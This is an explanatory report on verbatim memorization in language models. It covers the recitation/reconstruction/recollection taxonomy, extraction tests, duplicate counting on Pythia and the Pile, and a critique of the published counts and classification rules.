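# Recitation, reconstruction and recollection: three kinds of memorization in language models

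## What memorization means for a language model

Large language models learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. Sometimes they continue it with an exact copy of a passage from that training data, which researchers call verbatim memorization. The copied text can be of quite different sorts, such as software licenses, Bible verses, runs of consecutive numbers, and occasionally a passage that occurs only two or three times in the training data. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that treating all of this as one phenomenon hides important differences, and they divided it into three kinds according to how often the text occurs in the training data and whether it follows a pattern.

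*SoK*, a survey by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), also uses "memorization" for facts, algorithms and writing styles, all of which a model can learn without copying a sentence. Much of this is desirable, since a model needs to learn facts to answer questions. Verbatim memorization is narrower and has the advantage that anyone with the training data can check for it by comparing the model's output with that data.

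### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a string of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training repeats this prediction across the training text and adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Passages are stored as a by-product of this process, without a separate storage step. If training pushes the probability of the correct next token close to 1 at every position in a passage, the model can produce the whole passage from its opening words.

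To write text, the program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the string and runs the model again. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With greedy decoding, the same prompt always produces the same output.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. If the model assigns the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, each computed from the tokens before it, then

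perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the three tokens in "the cat sat" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If each token had a probability of 0.99, the perplexity would be about 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. Memorized text has low perplexity, but so does easily predicted text, such as a list of numbers in order. This overlap causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

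### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. After the last layer, it converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Each layer contains two kinds of component.

Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for each earlier token and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current vector. A head can use this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and bring forward whatever came after it, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase. Heads may also matter for memorized text. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) summarizes work by Stoehr and colleagues, who traced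 memorization in a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, partly to a single head in layer 1 that attends to rare tokens.

The other component is the feed-forward or MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, the hidden layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in it, and projects the result back to the original length. Each unit of the hidden layer is a neuron. A neuron responds strongly when the incoming vector matches the pattern in its input weights, and it adds a pattern of its own to the output. Some researchers therefore think of MLP blocks as lookup tables, in which a particular context retrieves particular content.

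### Extractability

Most work on verbatim memorization uses a definition from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A passage from the training data is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, prompted with the passage's first k tokens and decoded greedily, outputs the rest exactly. In the paper's toy example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model outputs the number when prompted with the first four words.

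Prashanth and colleagues set k to 32. They prompt the model with the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage, and the passage is 32-extractable only if the model correctly generates all 32 tokens of the continuation.

Carlini and colleagues give a real example of this procedure, with a prompt and continuation of 50 tokens each instead of 32. The prompt comes from the Apache License notice that programmers paste at the top of their source files, and it ends with "Unless required by applicable law or agreed". The most probable next token is "to". The program appends it and runs the model again, which yields "in", then "writing", and so on through the disclaimer of warranties until 50 tokens are complete. All four sizes of GPT-Neo in the study, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, produced the 50 tokens exactly.

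The test is strict. Another version of the same license, in which every line starts with two slashes, occurs 5,526 times in the training data. The 6-billion-parameter model inserted one extra pair of slashes when it continued that version, so by the definition it had not memorized the passage. A softer measure, the memorization score, is the share of continuation tokens that match position by position, so one wrong token in 32 gives a score of about 0.97.

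The test also misses a good deal of memorization. Carlini and colleagues, whose evaluation set deliberately contained many duplicated passages, could extract 33% of sequences from the 6-billion-parameter model with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt. A passage that fails the test with 32 tokens of context might well pass with more. Greedy decoding also shows only whether the model produces the exact continuation, not how probable that continuation was. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, used the probabilities instead. They found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assigns passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any comparable passage in a later novel by the same author, which the model cannot have trained on. Yet only 12.3% of the book would be almost certain to come out within 100,000 attempts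 per passage. Even so, prompting for an exact continuation remains the usual test, and *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (October 2026) still starts from it.

### Would the model have written it anyway?

If a training passage is extractable, the model can produce it, but it might have been able to do so without training on that passage. Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave their prompts to GPT-2, an older family of models with different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages exactly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. One passage GPT-2 completed was a price list that runs from $165.00 to $260.00 in the prompt and continues in steps of ten dollars. Others were well-known texts that were probably in its training data too.

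Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the question into a definition. The counterfactual memorization of a document x is

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. To estimate it they trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, every model on a random quarter of the documents, so that any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300. A news report typed entirely in capitals scored 0.65. A stock-market notice that exists in many near-identical versions scored 0.04, because a model that lacks one version still trains on the others.

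A counterfactual definition comes closer to what most people mean by memorizing, but it requires training the model hundreds of times, which is impractical for a large one. It would also change the subject of this report. Prashanth and colleagues concede that with this definition there might be little recitation or reconstruction to find.

An easier check is to run the extraction test on similar text that the model cannot have trained on. Cooper and colleagues did this with Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but it also completed 1.84% of passages written after its training ended, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was just predictability. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A 32-token continuation falls between these lengths,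 so lucky completions are probably a small part of the total for ordinary prose. The Wikipedia figures don't show whether the same is true of price lists and numbered tables.

### Pythia, the Pile and the list of memorized sequences

Almost everything known about the three kinds of memorization comes from one family of models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced these models, built for research on training and scale, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The smallest has 6 layers with 8 attention heads each, and the largest has 36 layers with 40 heads each. All sizes processed the same text in the same order, and the developers saved 154 checkpoints of each (copies of the model at successive points in training). Researchers can therefore follow a single passage through training, or compare a small and a large model on it, knowing that both trained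 on the same data. Even the 12-billion-parameter model is small and weak by present standards.

The training text is the Pile, a public English-language collection of books, web pages, source code and other material. Pythia exists in two versions, one trained on about 300 billion tokens of the original Pile and one trained on a deduplicated copy, from which the developers had removed near-identical documents. The deduplicated Pile has about 207 billion tokens, and training covered it roughly one and a half times. Prashanth and colleagues studied this second version. Its training text still contains highly duplicated passages, because removing near-identical documents does not remove a license notice or a Bible verse that appears in thousands of otherwise different ones.

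The memorized passages come from a separate project, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, in which Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues wanted to forecast, before training a large model, which passages it would memorize. They ran the 32-token test on Pythia and published the list of sequences that passed. Pythia's training data comes in sequences of 2,049 tokens, and they tested only the first 64 tokens of each, because running a model over all of the text would have taken about a third as much compute as training it. The list is therefore complete for those openings but does not cover the remaining 97% of the text. Many entries begin in the middle of a sentence because the sequences do not line up with the starts of documents. Biderman, Schoelkopf and their coauthors, who also used a length of 32 tokens, say they chose it "largely arbitrarily".

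None of this would be possible if the model's developer kept the training data private. An outsider could still prompt the model and recognize a famous text in the output, but could not count the copies of that text in the training data, and that count separates recitation from recollection. The outsider also could not draw a fair sample of the passages the model failed to memorize, which any explanation of memorization needs for comparison. Researchers also find much more memorization when they have the data. An early attack on GPT-2 found about 600 memorized examples, which the researchers had to identify by hand. With the Pile to test against, Carlini and colleagues could estimate that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

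### The three kinds

Recitation is the memorization of text with many copies in the training data, which in practice means more than five exact duplicates. One example from Prashanth and colleagues is a blog's description of itself as "a regular guy's view of life, food, cocktails, fitness, and fun". The description has 52 copies, presumably because it appeared on many of the site's pages.

Reconstruction is the exact reproduction of text that follows a repeating or incrementing template. One example is the sequence of whole numbers from 181 to 202, separated by spaces, which appears only twice in the training data.

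Recollection is the memorization of text that fits neither description. One example is a passage from a legal document, also with 2 copies, that lists "the wishes of the child" among the factors in a custody decision.

The names come from everyday descriptions of human memory. People recite a quotation after hearing it many times, reconstruct a passage by remembering its general pattern and filling in the gaps, and sometimes recollect a fragment of something they met only once. Zhang and colleagues had already borrowed a related distinction from psychology, between episodic memory of particular events and semantic memory of general knowledge, and said they would like language models to have only the semantic kind. Such comparisons should not carry much weight, because the rules that assign a passage to a kind are based only on its text and number of copies. They cannot show that a model does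 anything different internally when it recollects than when it recites. That question needs experiments, and later sections discuss the doubts about it.

### Why the distinction could matter

Memorization has its most immediate consequences in copyright. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports a German judgment of November 2025 that memorized song lyrics in a language model count as a reproduction under copyright law. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the dispute as pending before a higher court. In the United States, Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.) If they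 are right, such cases will depend a good deal on what a successful extraction proves. Prashanth and colleagues think recitation is the most relevant kind of memorization here, since a popular book's most quoted passages also have the most copies online, though recollection could expose rarer works. Reconstruction is poor evidence of a stored copy, because a model may be able to complete the pattern without having trained on that text.

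For privacy, though, the worrying kind is recollection, because a person's phone number or medical details may occur only once or twice in the training data. Removing duplicates does little to prevent it. Carlini and colleagues found that their models rarely memorized text that occurred only once, which is somewhat reassuring, but they also expected larger models to memorize many sequences that are repeated only a few times.

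Reconstruction is most relevant to researchers who study generalization, a model's ability to handle text it did not train on. A model that correctly continues the sequence 181, 182, 183 from a training passage meets the extraction test for memorization, but it may equally have learned to count.

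## Sorting memorized text into the three kinds

Prashanth and colleagues sort memorized passages in four steps, which a program can carry out without running the model.

1. Count the exact copies of the continuation, the last 32 tokens of the 64-token passage, in the training data.
2. If there are more than five, the passage is a candidate for recitation.
3. If there are five or fewer, run the template test. A passage that passes is a candidate for reconstruction.
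4. Any other passage is a candidate for recollection.

A candidate counts as recitation, reconstruction or recollection if the model has memorized it. The rules also apply to text that the model has not memorized, so researchers can compare memorized and unmemorized passages within a kind. For that comparison, Prashanth and colleagues drew a random sample of about 3% of the training sequences. The results for both groups are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in the dataset *generation-semantic-filters* from the account usvsnsp. The dataset includes about 5 million randomly chosen sequences for each model.

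### Counting the copies

The continuation always occupies tokens 33 to 64 of a training sequence, but a copy of it can appear anywhere, so the search has to cover every window of 32 consecutive tokens. The public file of counts, *generation-num-duplicates* by usvsnsp, has 146 million rows for the deduplicated data, which matches the number of training sequences. Each sequence has 2,049 tokens and therefore 2,018 windows, for a total of about 295 billion. Comparing every continuation with every window would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ comparisons.

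Prashanth and colleagues avoid this with a hash, a number computed from a text in such a way that identical texts always get identical numbers. Every token in a model's vocabulary has an index number. If c₁, c₂, … c₃₂ are the index numbers of the tokens in a window, its hash is

H = (c₁ + c₂ × P + c₃ × P² + … + c₃₂ × P³¹) mod M

where P is the prime 60,013, M is the prime 10¹⁸ + 3, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. The powers of P make the order of the tokens count. With P = 10 and M = 97, for example, the three tokens 3, 1, 4 give 3 + 10 + 400 = 413, which leaves a remainder of 25, while 4, 1, 3 leaves 23.

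The hash is "rolling" because the program can get the value for one window from the value for its neighbor. When the window moves one token toward the start of the text, c₃₂ drops out and a new token c₀ comes in at the front:

H(new) = (c₀ + P × (H − c₃₂ × P³¹)) mod M

That takes a few operations instead of 32 multiplications. The program hashes every window, keeps those whose hash equals the hash of some continuation, and then compares the actual tokens. The last step removes false matches, which occur because two different texts can leave the same remainder. If the hash spreads texts evenly over its 10¹⁸ possible values, the whole search should produce about 40 of them. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, published the project's code as *Semantic Memorization* (2023), with separate scripts for the hash matches and the exact comparison.

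The count covers only the continuation, so a passage with a rare opening and a common ending is a candidate for recitation, even if the two occur together only once. The program hashes the continuation's own window along with the others, so a count of 1 should mean that the text occurs nowhere else.

A count of 2 is harder to interpret. Training went through the deduplicated Pile about one and a half times. If the search covered everything the model trained on, a passage that appears once in the Pile but was used in both passes would have a count of 2. The paper's wording and examples are consistent with this reading. Of the 16 published cases of reconstruction and recollection, ten have a count of exactly 2 and one has a count of 1. If this reading is right, a few of the passages just over the threshold would have only three or four separate copies in the Pile.

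### Why the threshold is more than five

Six copies is a low threshold for calling a text highly duplicated, since some texts have thousands. Prashanth and colleagues chose it based on how the perplexity gap between memorized and unmemorized passages changes with the number of copies.

They measured the gap by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which expresses how far one distribution departs from another. Suppose the perplexities fall into a number of ranges, and a share p(x) of memorized passages and a share q(x) of unmemorized passages fall into range x. Then

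KL divergence = the sum over all x of p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

If 90% of the memorized passages and 50% of the unmemorized ones have low perplexity, and the rest have high perplexity, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If 90% of both groups have low perplexity, the divergence is zero, and perplexity doesn't help tell them apart.

For Pythia 12B, the divergence was highest for passages with six duplicates and close to zero for highly duplicated ones. The near-zero divergence makes sense because a model trained on hundreds of copies of a license predicts it well even where it misses a token and so fails the extraction test. Prashanth and colleagues concluded that the relationship between perplexity, duplication and memorization changes at the peak, and put the boundary there.

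This is a fairly weak argument for a boundary between two kinds of memorization. A curve that rises to a peak and then falls need not have a break anywhere. The threshold also puts passages with exactly six copies, for which perplexity separates the groups best, in the same kind as passages for which it hardly separates them. And the peak comes from one model, though the threshold is applied to models of every size.

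Prashanth and colleagues compared their threshold of more than five copies with thresholds of more than one and more than ten by training statistical models to predict which passages Pythia would memorize. Five was not clearly better than the alternatives, though neither of them was generally better than five. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tried much larger values in a different test, in which small classifiers had to recognize the kinds from a model's attention weights. The score for the class they recognized worst was 64.7 out of 100 with a threshold of 5, 61.8 with 50 and 59.7 with 1,000. A low threshold therefore seems reasonable, but these results don't show that a passage with six copies differs in kind from one with five.

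### The template test

Before the taxonomy existed, researchers had already objected on the project page of EleutherAI's *Semantic Memorization* that the extraction test treats predictable text as undesirable memorization, when much of it is harmless. They tried to identify such text automatically with the template test, which covers text that repeats, such as "Go Go Go", and text in which numbers go up or down by a fixed step.

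The program first cuts the text into pieces. To look for repetition, it treats each character as a piece. To look for incrementing numbers, it splits the text at spaces, converts numerals in other bases (such as hexadecimal) to decimal, and removes escape sequences. It also separates digits from whatever surrounds them, so that "file3" becomes "file" and "3", but keeps digits on either side of a period together as one number. A text with fewer than three numbers cannot count as incrementing.

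Next, the program looks for a period, the number of pieces after which the pattern starts again. It tries every period from 1 up to half the number of pieces. (The paper has "less than half" at one point, but its example uses periods 1 to 5 for a text of ten pieces.) For a period of 5, the program puts pieces 1, 6, 11 and so on into one group, pieces 2, 7, 12 and so on into the next, and continues until it has five groups. It then checks each group.

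- If the group contains only text, all its pieces must be identical.
- If it contains only numbers, they must form an arithmetic progression, which means that each differs from the one before by the same amount. A difference of zero counts as repetition.
- If it mixes text and numbers, the group fails.

A period works only if every group passes. The whole text counts as a template if at least one period works, and as an incrementing template if the numbers also change in at least one group.

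Because every group must pass, the test is strict about wording. But it is surprisingly lax about numbers when the period is close to half the length of the text, because most groups then have only two members, and any two numbers form an arithmetic progression. For example, the invented line "width 40 height 25 width 61 height 8 width" passes as an incrementing template with a period of four, since the words repeat, 40 and 61 differ by 21, and 25 and 8 differ by −17. Nobody could have predicted 61 or 8 from what came before, so a model that completed the line exactly would probably have stored the numbers. The rules would still classify the line as reconstruction.

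### Four passages worked through

Prashanth and colleagues published 24 examples with their counts, half natural language and half code. A separate classifier distinguished code from natural language, and its result doesn't affect which of the three kinds an example is sorted into. Four of the examples show how the steps work.

A Bible verse labeled "NASB" (New American Standard Bible) contains the words "the unrighteous will not inherit the kingdom of God". Its count is 175, far above five, so it is a candidate for recitation and doesn't need the template test. It is a case of recitation because the model also produces the continuation exactly.

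The second passage is a list of what look like section numbers, which begins "28-63, 28-64, 28-65" and continues to 28-78. With only 3 copies, it goes on to the template test. The passage opens with a comma left over from the previous item, and separating the digits from the punctuation gives the pieces

, | 28 | - | 63 | , | 28 | - | 64 | , | 28 | - | 65 …

Periods of one, two and three fail. A period of four gives these groups:

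| Group | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a comma each time | constant text |
| 2 | 28, 28, 28, … 28 | constant number |
| 3 | a hyphen each time | constant text |
| 4 | 63, 64, 65, … 78 | rises by 1 |

All four pass and one of them changes, so this is an incrementing template and the passage is a case of reconstruction.

The third example comes from the Book of Revelation and lists 12,000 people "from the tribe of Simeon", then 12,000 from the tribe of Levi, and so on through Issachar, Zebulun and Joseph. It has 7 copies, which makes it recitation. The order of the rules doesn't affect this result, because the passage doesn't qualify as reconstruction despite its obvious pattern. The names change, so with a period of nine pieces, one group contains five different names, Simeon, Levi, Issachar, Zebulun and Joseph. No other period works either. With two fewer copies, the passage would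 be recollection, although a reader would say that its most striking feature is its template.

The order matters for text that passes both tests, such as a run of consecutive numbers that appears in hundreds of documents. Because the duplicate rule comes first, such a run counts as recitation, and only templated text that is also rare counts as reconstruction. When Dentan and colleagues reversed the order in their attention test, the score changed from 64.7 to 65.2, so their results give little reason to prefer either order.

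The fourth example is a piece of C code with 2 copies. Each line gives a name to a position in memory, and the whole lines look like this:

`#define PROBE_CPU_Q3_OFFSET (PROBE_FIRST_FPREG_OFFSET + (3 * FPREG_SIZE))`

The line before it multiplies by 2, and the line after it defines `PROBE_CPU_Q4_OFFSET`. Anyone who has read two such lines can write the next, yet the published label is recollection. The written rules do produce that label, but for a trivial reason. The passage starts in the middle of a line, so its first piece is the fragment `OFFSET`. With a period of ten, nine of the ten groups pass. The remaining group fails because it contains both `OFFSET` and the complete `(PROBE_FIRST_FPREG_OFFSET`, which are not identical. Without that fragment, the same code would have been labeled a reconstruction.

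### Where the rules put text in the wrong kind

The same accident occurs in another of the four recollected code examples, a series of functions named `mode_custom_5`, `mode_custom_6` and so on. The example begins with the last part of the preceding function, and again only the first group fails. Such broken first words must be common in the list.

However, the written rules do not reproduce all the published labels. One example of reconstruction is code that defines flags ending in `XMM3`, `XMM4` and `XMM5`. It opens with the fragment `XMM3`, while the later lines have a much longer name, so under these rules it should fail as the PROBE_CPU passage does. The program presumably handles incomplete words in a way the paper doesn't describe. For repeating the sorting, the released code or labels are therefore a better basis than a test rebuilt from the appendix.

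Prashanth and colleagues do not claim that their two patterns cover every template. They acknowledge that recollected code is largely patterned text that falls outside their definition. Dentan and colleagues give another example of a passage labeled "recollection" that they think clearly belongs under reconstruction. They propose a broader class, "guess", for memorized text that is mostly predictable from the prompt.

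These errors all make recollection look more common than it is, because it has no test of its own and passages are classed as recollection when they fail the other two tests. Copies that the count misses and patterns that the template test misses therefore inflate the apparent number of rare passages that a model has memorized.

The natural-language examples suggest that this happens often. One case of recollection is a verse from the Gospel of Luke about entering "through the narrow door", with a count of 4. The verse must occur in the Pile far more often, but the count includes only copies with the same 32 tokens, so it misses those without this passage's verse numbers. Another case quotes the Supreme Court's decision in *Williams v. Taylor* on when a state court's ruling is "contrary to clearly established Federal law". Its count is 5, so one more copy would have made it a recitation.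 A similar legal passage, which quotes the Court's decision in *Celotex* on summary judgment, has 86 copies and is a recitation. A model seems very unlikely to store these two legal passages in different ways.

Prashanth and colleagues noticed that such examples look like misclassified recitations. They suggest that the model memorizes the small differences between versions, in the translation of a religious text or the numbering of a legal one. That may be right, but the name "recollection" suggests memory of a rare text, and the model would have learned only the details from the rare version. It would have learned most of the passage from fuzzy duplicates, the near-identical copies that the exact count leaves out.

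Both a Bible verse with unusual numbering and a private phone number can be candidates for recollection. A large number of recollected passages is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model has memorized many private details.

### How reliable the list of memorized passages is

The sorting also depends on the published list it starts from. Prashanth and colleagues left out the 160-million-parameter Pythia model because its entries differed so much from the other models' that they suspected a data error, though they could not rule out a real effect.

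A more general problem is that the extraction test does not always give the same result when researchers rerun it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, retested a sample of memorized passages from the list for models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For around 10 to 20% of the passages, they could not confirm that the model produces the continuation. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and they think the likely cause is small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used to make the original list.

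Such differences are normal. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and a different chip or program may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits. This usually has no effect on the text, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other one. A passage fails if any of its 32 tokens changes. If each token independently had a 0.5% chance of changing, about 15% of passages would fail (1 − 0.995³² ≈ 0.15), which is in the middle of the range that Eichin and colleagues found.

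Their sample was small and selective. It had 64 memorized passages for each model, half recited and half recollected. They used the published duplicate counts and the same threshold, but replaced the template test with a rougher filter that rejected text with typical code characters, many capitals, more than five digits or repeated substrings. The failure rate for code and number sequences could therefore be higher or lower. They also don't report separate rates for recited and recollected passages, so it is unclear whether the failures would change the proportions of the kinds or only reduce the totals.

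Eichin and colleagues do not think the discrepancy undermines their own analysis, but they question whether an exact match of 32 tokens is a robust definition of memorization. The passages that failed probably each had at least one token that the model rated only slightly more likely than another. A passage can therefore count as memorized when the test is run on one computer but not on another, even with the same model and training data.

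## Counting each kind across model sizes and training time

Prashanth and colleagues counted the sorted passages for seven fully trained models. The percentages below are shares of each model's memorized passages.

| Model | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 (88.1%) | 30,430 (7.4%) | 18,468 (4.5%) |
| 410M | 690,726 (85.2%) | 46,076 (5.7%) | 74,238 (9.2%) |
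| 1B | 878,456 (85.0%) | 49,253 (4.8%) | 105,163 (10.2%) |
| 1.4B | 887,549 (84.7%) | 49,435 (4.7%) | 111,120 (10.6%) |
| 2.8B | 1,141,180 (84.2%) | 52,416 (3.9%) | 161,620 (11.9%) |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 (84.3%) | 53,968 (3.2%) | 210,314 (12.5%) |
| 12B | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

The shares for the 12B model are recalculated from the counts, because the published ones contain a mistake.

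From the smallest model (70M) to the largest (12B), recitation grows 4.3 times, reconstruction 1.8 times and recollection 13.5 times. Prashanth and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to memorize rarer text that cannot be trivially reconstructed. The counts support this, but recollection starts from a very small base. The 12B model has about 231,000 more recollected passages than the 70M model, but 1.2 million more recited ones. Some of the extra recollected passages must also be unusual versions of common text.

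They infer from the slow growth of reconstruction that the smallest models extrapolate repeating and incrementing templates almost as well as the largest. This is fair for the models from 1B to 12B, since reconstruction grows by only 12% over that range while recollection more than doubles. But it overstates the ability of the 70M model, which completes only 55% as many of these passages as the 12B model.

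### Shares and chances

A kind's share of the memorized text can fall even when a larger model is more likely to memorize a candidate of that kind. Suppose a training set has 1,000 highly duplicated passages and 99,000 rare ones, and a model memorizes 500 of the duplicated passages and 100 of the rare ones. Recitation then makes up 83% of the memorized text. The chance of memorization is 50% for a duplicated passage and 0.1% for a rare one. If a larger model memorizes 600 duplicated passages and 200 rare ones, recitation's share falls to 75%, although the chance for a duplicated passage rises to 60%.

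In the real table, recitation's share also falls slightly with model size, even though larger models recite far more sequences. All the models trained on the same text and so had the same candidates, which means that each count grows by the same factor as the chance of memorizing a candidate of that kind. The 12B model was 13.5 times as likely as the 70M model to memorize a recollection candidate.

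### The 12B model during training

Prashanth and colleagues also counted each kind at seven checkpoints of the 12B model, after 23, 44, 65, 85, 105, 126 and 146 million training sequences. These are the checkpoints at which Biderman and colleagues tested the models in their earlier project.

| Training completed | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 137,681 (84.3%) | 7,960 (4.9%) | 17,777 (10.9%) | 163,418 |
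| 30% | 301,146 (83.9%) | 15,379 (4.3%) | 42,338 (11.8%) | 358,863 |
| 44% | 489,629 (83.7%) | 23,333 (4.0%) | 72,105 (12.3%) | 585,067 |
| 58% | 710,823 (83.4%) | 31,260 (3.7%) | 109,985 (12.9%) | 852,068 |
| 72% | 999,867 (83.6%) | 38,999 (3.3%) | 156,712 (13.1%) | 1,195,578 |
| 86% | 1,308,538 (83.7%) | 47,145 (3.0%) | 208,372 (13.3%) | 1,564,055 |
| 100% | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 249,733 (13.3%) | 1,871,216 |

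For the finished model, the published shares are 84.56% recitation, 4.10% reconstruction and 11.34% recollection, but the counts printed beside them give 83.71%, 2.95% and 13.35%. The published shares can't all be calculated from these counts using the same total, because they imply totals of about 1.85 million passages for recitation, 1.34 million for reconstruction and 2.20 million for recollection. All the other published shares, for the smaller models and the earlier checkpoints, agree with their counts.

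The mistake affects one of the paper's findings. Prashanth and colleagues reported a sudden increase in reconstruction after about 86% of training and conjectured that the model had made a breakthrough in generalizing more complex templates. In the published shares, reconstruction jumps from 3.01% to 4.10% in the last part of training, and recollection drops from 13.32% to 11.34%. But the counts show no jump in reconstruction, which grew by 7,969 passages in the last interval and 8,146 in the one before. Recollection also kept growing, and its share rose slightly instead of falling.

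The counts are more likely to be right than the published shares, because the counts continue the earlier trends smoothly, both over training and from the 6.9B model to the 12B model, while the shares break both trends. The template test would also probably miss the supposed breakthrough, because passages that follow more complex templates mostly count as recollection.

There seems to be no published correction. The ICLR 2025 version of the paper still has the faulty shares and the conjecture, and its figure is drawn from the same tables, so the figure is not an independent check on the shares. The README for EleutherAI's code lists notebooks for the prediction results, the correlations and the code classifier, but none for these counts. As of July 2025, the code had not changed since November 2024. The takeaways on the poster by Prashanth and colleagues do not depend on the jump. They are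 that larger models memorize rarer text and that duplication alone does not explain the growth of memorization.

### Does memorization grow faster or slower than training?

The number of memorized passages grew faster than the amount of training. Between the 16% checkpoint and the end, training increased by a factor of 6.3 and memorized passages by a factor of 11.5. Every interval added more passages than the one before, except the last, which added 307,161 after 368,477. Prashanth and colleagues nevertheless write that memorization increases sub-linearly, which would normally mean more slowly than the amount of training. They used this claim to argue that a model does not simply memorize each new passage with a fixed probability. Their conclusion still holds, because faster-than-linear growth also rules out a fixed probability.

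The count at each checkpoint may instead cover only the text that the model had trained on by then. In that case, memorized passages rise from 0.71% to 1.28% of that text. This rate grows by a factor of 1.8 while the amount of training grows by a factor of 6.3, so the rate grows sub-linearly, although the total does not.

The reconstruction counts suggest that each checkpoint was tested only on the text it had already trained on. The number of reconstructions grows almost exactly in proportion to that text, so the rate changes little, from 346 per million sequences at the first checkpoint to 377 at the end. If every checkpoint had been tested on all the data, the number should have been high early on and then leveled off, because a model that has learned to count should be able to continue a numbered list whether or not it has trained on it. The model could apparently complete these templates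 about as well after 16% of training as after all of it. The rate of recitation rises 1.8 times, from about 5,990 to 10,730 per million, and the rate of recollection rises 2.2 times, from 770 to 1,710.

Another measurement by Biderman and colleagues is consistent with this. They tracked memorization of only the first 23 million sequences as the 12B model trained on the original Pile. The finished model could still reproduce 91.8% of the passages it had memorized by the first checkpoint. Those retained passages were only half of what it had memorized from the same sequences by the end of training, so the other half became extractable later. The number of memorized passages from these sequences therefore grew by a factor of 0.918/0.5, or about 1.8, the same as the growth in the overall rate for the deduplicated model. The model trained on the original Pile made only one pass through its data,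 so the second pass through the deduplicated Pile is probably not the main reason for the growth.

Repeated exposure is another possible explanation for the increase. Recitation accounts for 83.7% of the passages added between the 16% checkpoint and the end of training, and its share falls until 58% of training, then rises slightly. These figures contradict Prashanth and colleagues' argument that repeated exposure cannot be the only cause because recitation would then be the main source of the increase, whereas its share falls. The counts do support their more modest conclusion that repeated exposure to highly duplicated text cannot explain everything, since about 279,000 of the added passages belong to the other two kinds. Repetition may still explain some of those, because a recollected passage can have up to five copies.

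### Code and prose

Prashanth and colleagues took all the passages that their classifier confidently labeled as code and calculated what proportion the model had memorized, then did the same for natural language. Models memorized a greater proportion of the code than of the natural language, for all three kinds of memorization, at every model size and throughout training. For both types of text, the proportion increased with model size for recitation and recollection but changed little for reconstruction.

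The classifier gives each passage a score. Passages scoring 0.4 or below count as code, those scoring 0.525 or above count as natural language, and those in between are left out. The researchers chose these limits using 500 passages they labeled by hand, so that almost no passages would be misclassified. Since the classifier learned from samples of books and GitHub code, the omitted passages may well include many tables, lists and web pages that resemble neither.

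Prashanth and colleagues suggest that something intrinsic to code makes it easier to memorize, even in recollection, where duplication and obvious patterns should not explain it. This is doubtful because much of the recollected code follows patterns that the template test misses. Recited code may also be duplicated more than recited prose. Among the recited examples they published, four of the code examples have 227, 3,689, 5,310 and 18,963 copies, while the five natural-language examples have between 7 and 2,303. These examples are too few to settle the matter, but code and prose within the same kind of memorization may still differ in both repetition and predictability.

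### When individual passages are memorized and forgotten

The first checkpoint in these counts comes after 16% of training, when much of the learning has already happened. Eichin and colleagues also studied earlier checkpoints, mainly in Pythia 1B. They compared the recited and recollected passages with equally large control groups of passages that the finished model had not memorized. The model predicted the recited passages better than their controls after 256 training steps, and the recollected ones after 1,000, which is less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, it ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorized passages, almost twice the figure for the controls. The model's score on a test of basic grammar leveled off at around the same time, so it was memorizing passages while still learning the language.

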